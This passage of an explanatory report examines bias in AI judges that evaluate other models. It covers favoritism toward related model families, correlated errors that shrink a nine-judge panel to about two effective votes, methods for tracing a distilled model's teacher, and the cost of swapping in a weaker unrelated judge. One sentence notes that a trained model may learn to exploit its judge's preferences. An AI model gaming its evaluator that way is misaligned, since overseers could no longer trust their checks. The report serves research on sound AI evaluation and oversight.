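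A panel of judges dilutes favoritism because only some of its members are related to the model that wrote a given answer. If one judge in four gives an answer a bonus of 8 points, the panel's average rises by 2. If another judge gives the rival answer the same bonus, the two cancel out.

Using a panel of judges works only if the panel is balanced. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel containing one judge from each of their four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Favoritism probably doesn't explain all of these changes, because close contests can flip whenever a panel's membership changes. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

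Even a balanced panel has less independent information than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The calculation has three steps:

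1. For each judge, record a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right.
2. Calculate the correlation between the records of each of the 36 pairs of judges, and take the average, φ. Here it was 0.391.
3. With k as the number of judges, calculate the number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The result is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. If the errors were unrelated, φ would be zero and nine judges would provide nine effective votes. With φ at 0.391, five judges provide almost 2 effective votes, and even an unlimited number could provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

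The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These results can be compatible with Verga and colleagues' finding, because a panel may beat a typical judge and lose to the best one. But a developer needs labeled examples to find out which judge is best. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

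Using judges from different families did not eliminate the correlation between them. Only two of the 36 pairs came from the same family (two GPT models and two Llama 4 models). Even if both had the highest correlation Kohli found for any pair, 0.603, the average correlation across the other 34 pairs would still be about 0.38.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. A third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most, and a judge that chose a defensible minority answer was marked wrong. Kohli found that grouping items by human disagreement explained little of the correlation, but such groups can't capture everything that makes an item hard for a model. The panel also provided only about two effective votes on a test of which answers people prefer, so the result isn't limited to ambiguous sentences.

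A balanced panel reduces favoritism more effectively than shared errors, because preferences for different families can cancel out while mistakes common to all the judges remain. A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the nine judges were still wrong about 9% of the time when they all agreed.

### Recording and tracing lineage

Balancing a panel or calibrating a judge requires knowing which models are related. Developers usually disclose a model's family but often don't disclose its teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on. Li and colleagues looked for real cases of leakage on leaderboards and found few documented teacher-student pairs, which is one reason their comparison relied on three Vicuna models. Developers may have reason to keep a teacher secret, because training on a commercial model's answers can violate its provider's terms.

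Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's writing. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from five possible teachers. The obvious methods were unreliable. A student's text did not consistently resemble its own teacher's text most closely, and teachers did not always predict their own students' text best. Gemma, for example, had much higher perplexity on its own student's summaries than on some other students' summaries.

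Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues listed common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and verb, and trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by how often they used each sequence. On the students' text, the classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

Those rates are too low to rule out a relation between a judge and a student. The true teacher also has to be among the candidates, and the team warns that further training, or data from several teachers, could obscure the pattern.

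Later work has done better on real models. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) identified the right teacher among ten candidates for all seven distilled models tested, using little information about how the models were trained. But all seven were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show that the method works as well for other teachers.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces which parts of a student model's answer come from its teacher. The method compares the probabilities that the teacher and the original, untrained student assign to each part of the answer. Parts that the teacher finds much more likely probably come from the teacher. The method requires both models, so it can't identify an unknown teacher, but it could help test whether a judge favors the parts that came from a teacher related to it.

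Li and colleagues suggest using a detector of related models to correct a judge's verdicts. The detector would have to trace a model back further than its immediate teacher, since leakage persisted in their second-generation students.

A developer that trains its own chain of evaluators can avoid much of this investigation by recording, for every model, the starting weights, the writers of the training text, the source of the preference labels and the judge that supplied the rewards. These records would still have gaps wherever the chain uses an outside model or text of unknown origin.

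### Where a chain most needs an unrelated judge

The studies above test remedies at one or two steps, so how to distribute them along a recursive chain must be inferred. An unrelated judge is most needed when deciding which model should assist at the next level and whether it is good enough, because favoritism toward related models directly affects both decisions.

Replacing a related judge is less urgent when it ranks several answers by the same model during training. A bonus that applies equally to every answer doesn't change the ranking, and in Malik and colleagues' experiments a shared lineage even helped. The model may still learn to exploit the judge's preferences, so independence matters more for the audit than for the day-to-day rewards.

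Human labels are easiest to obtain at the first level, where people can assess the work alone. But correcting the bias there still leaves bias at the end if later levels add more. In the earlier invented example, where each level keeps 80% of the bias and adds 2 points, removing all of the initial 5 points would lower the bias at the fifth level only from 8.0 points to 5.9.

Labels from the first level may not help much in calibrating later judges, because contextual calibration relies on similar examples and the tasks at higher levels are deliberately different and harder. Developers will therefore need some new labels at each level where a model has to pass a check. For some tasks, they could get these labels without experts by running tests on programs or inserting known mistakes into otherwise good work.

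### What a weaker judge costs

An unrelated judge may be less capable than the related one it replaces. Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on how many answers the decision is based on. In an invented example, a strong judge overrates a related model by 3 points compared with an outsider, and its random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. A weak, unrelated judge has no bias, but its random error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The table gives each judge's chance of preferring the outsider when the outsider is better.

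| Outsider's true lead | Answers compared | Strong related judge | Weak unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 31% | 58% |
| 2 points | 100 | Almost 0% | 98% |
| 10 points | 1 | Over 99% | 84% |

The weak judge is better at deciding which of two similar models should assist at the next level, because its random errors average out over many answers, but the strong judge is better at catching a single answer that is clearly worse. A developer could therefore use the weak judge to compare models and the strong one to check individual answers.

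However, averaging helps only if the weak judge's errors are random. Suppose it misses a flaw that makes only the relative's answers 4 points worse. If the outsider is really 2 points better, the judge would score the relative 2 points higher, and averaging over more answers would only make the wrong verdict more certain. Kohli's results suggest that such consistent errors are common, even among judges from different families.

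Human labels can correct for this bias, but a weak judge only partly reduces the number needed. Kohli cites a 2025 theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues, who found that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half. An audit that would take 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still take at least 500 with such a judge. These labels are also hardest to get at the upper levels of a chain, where the newest model may be as capable as any unrelated judge.
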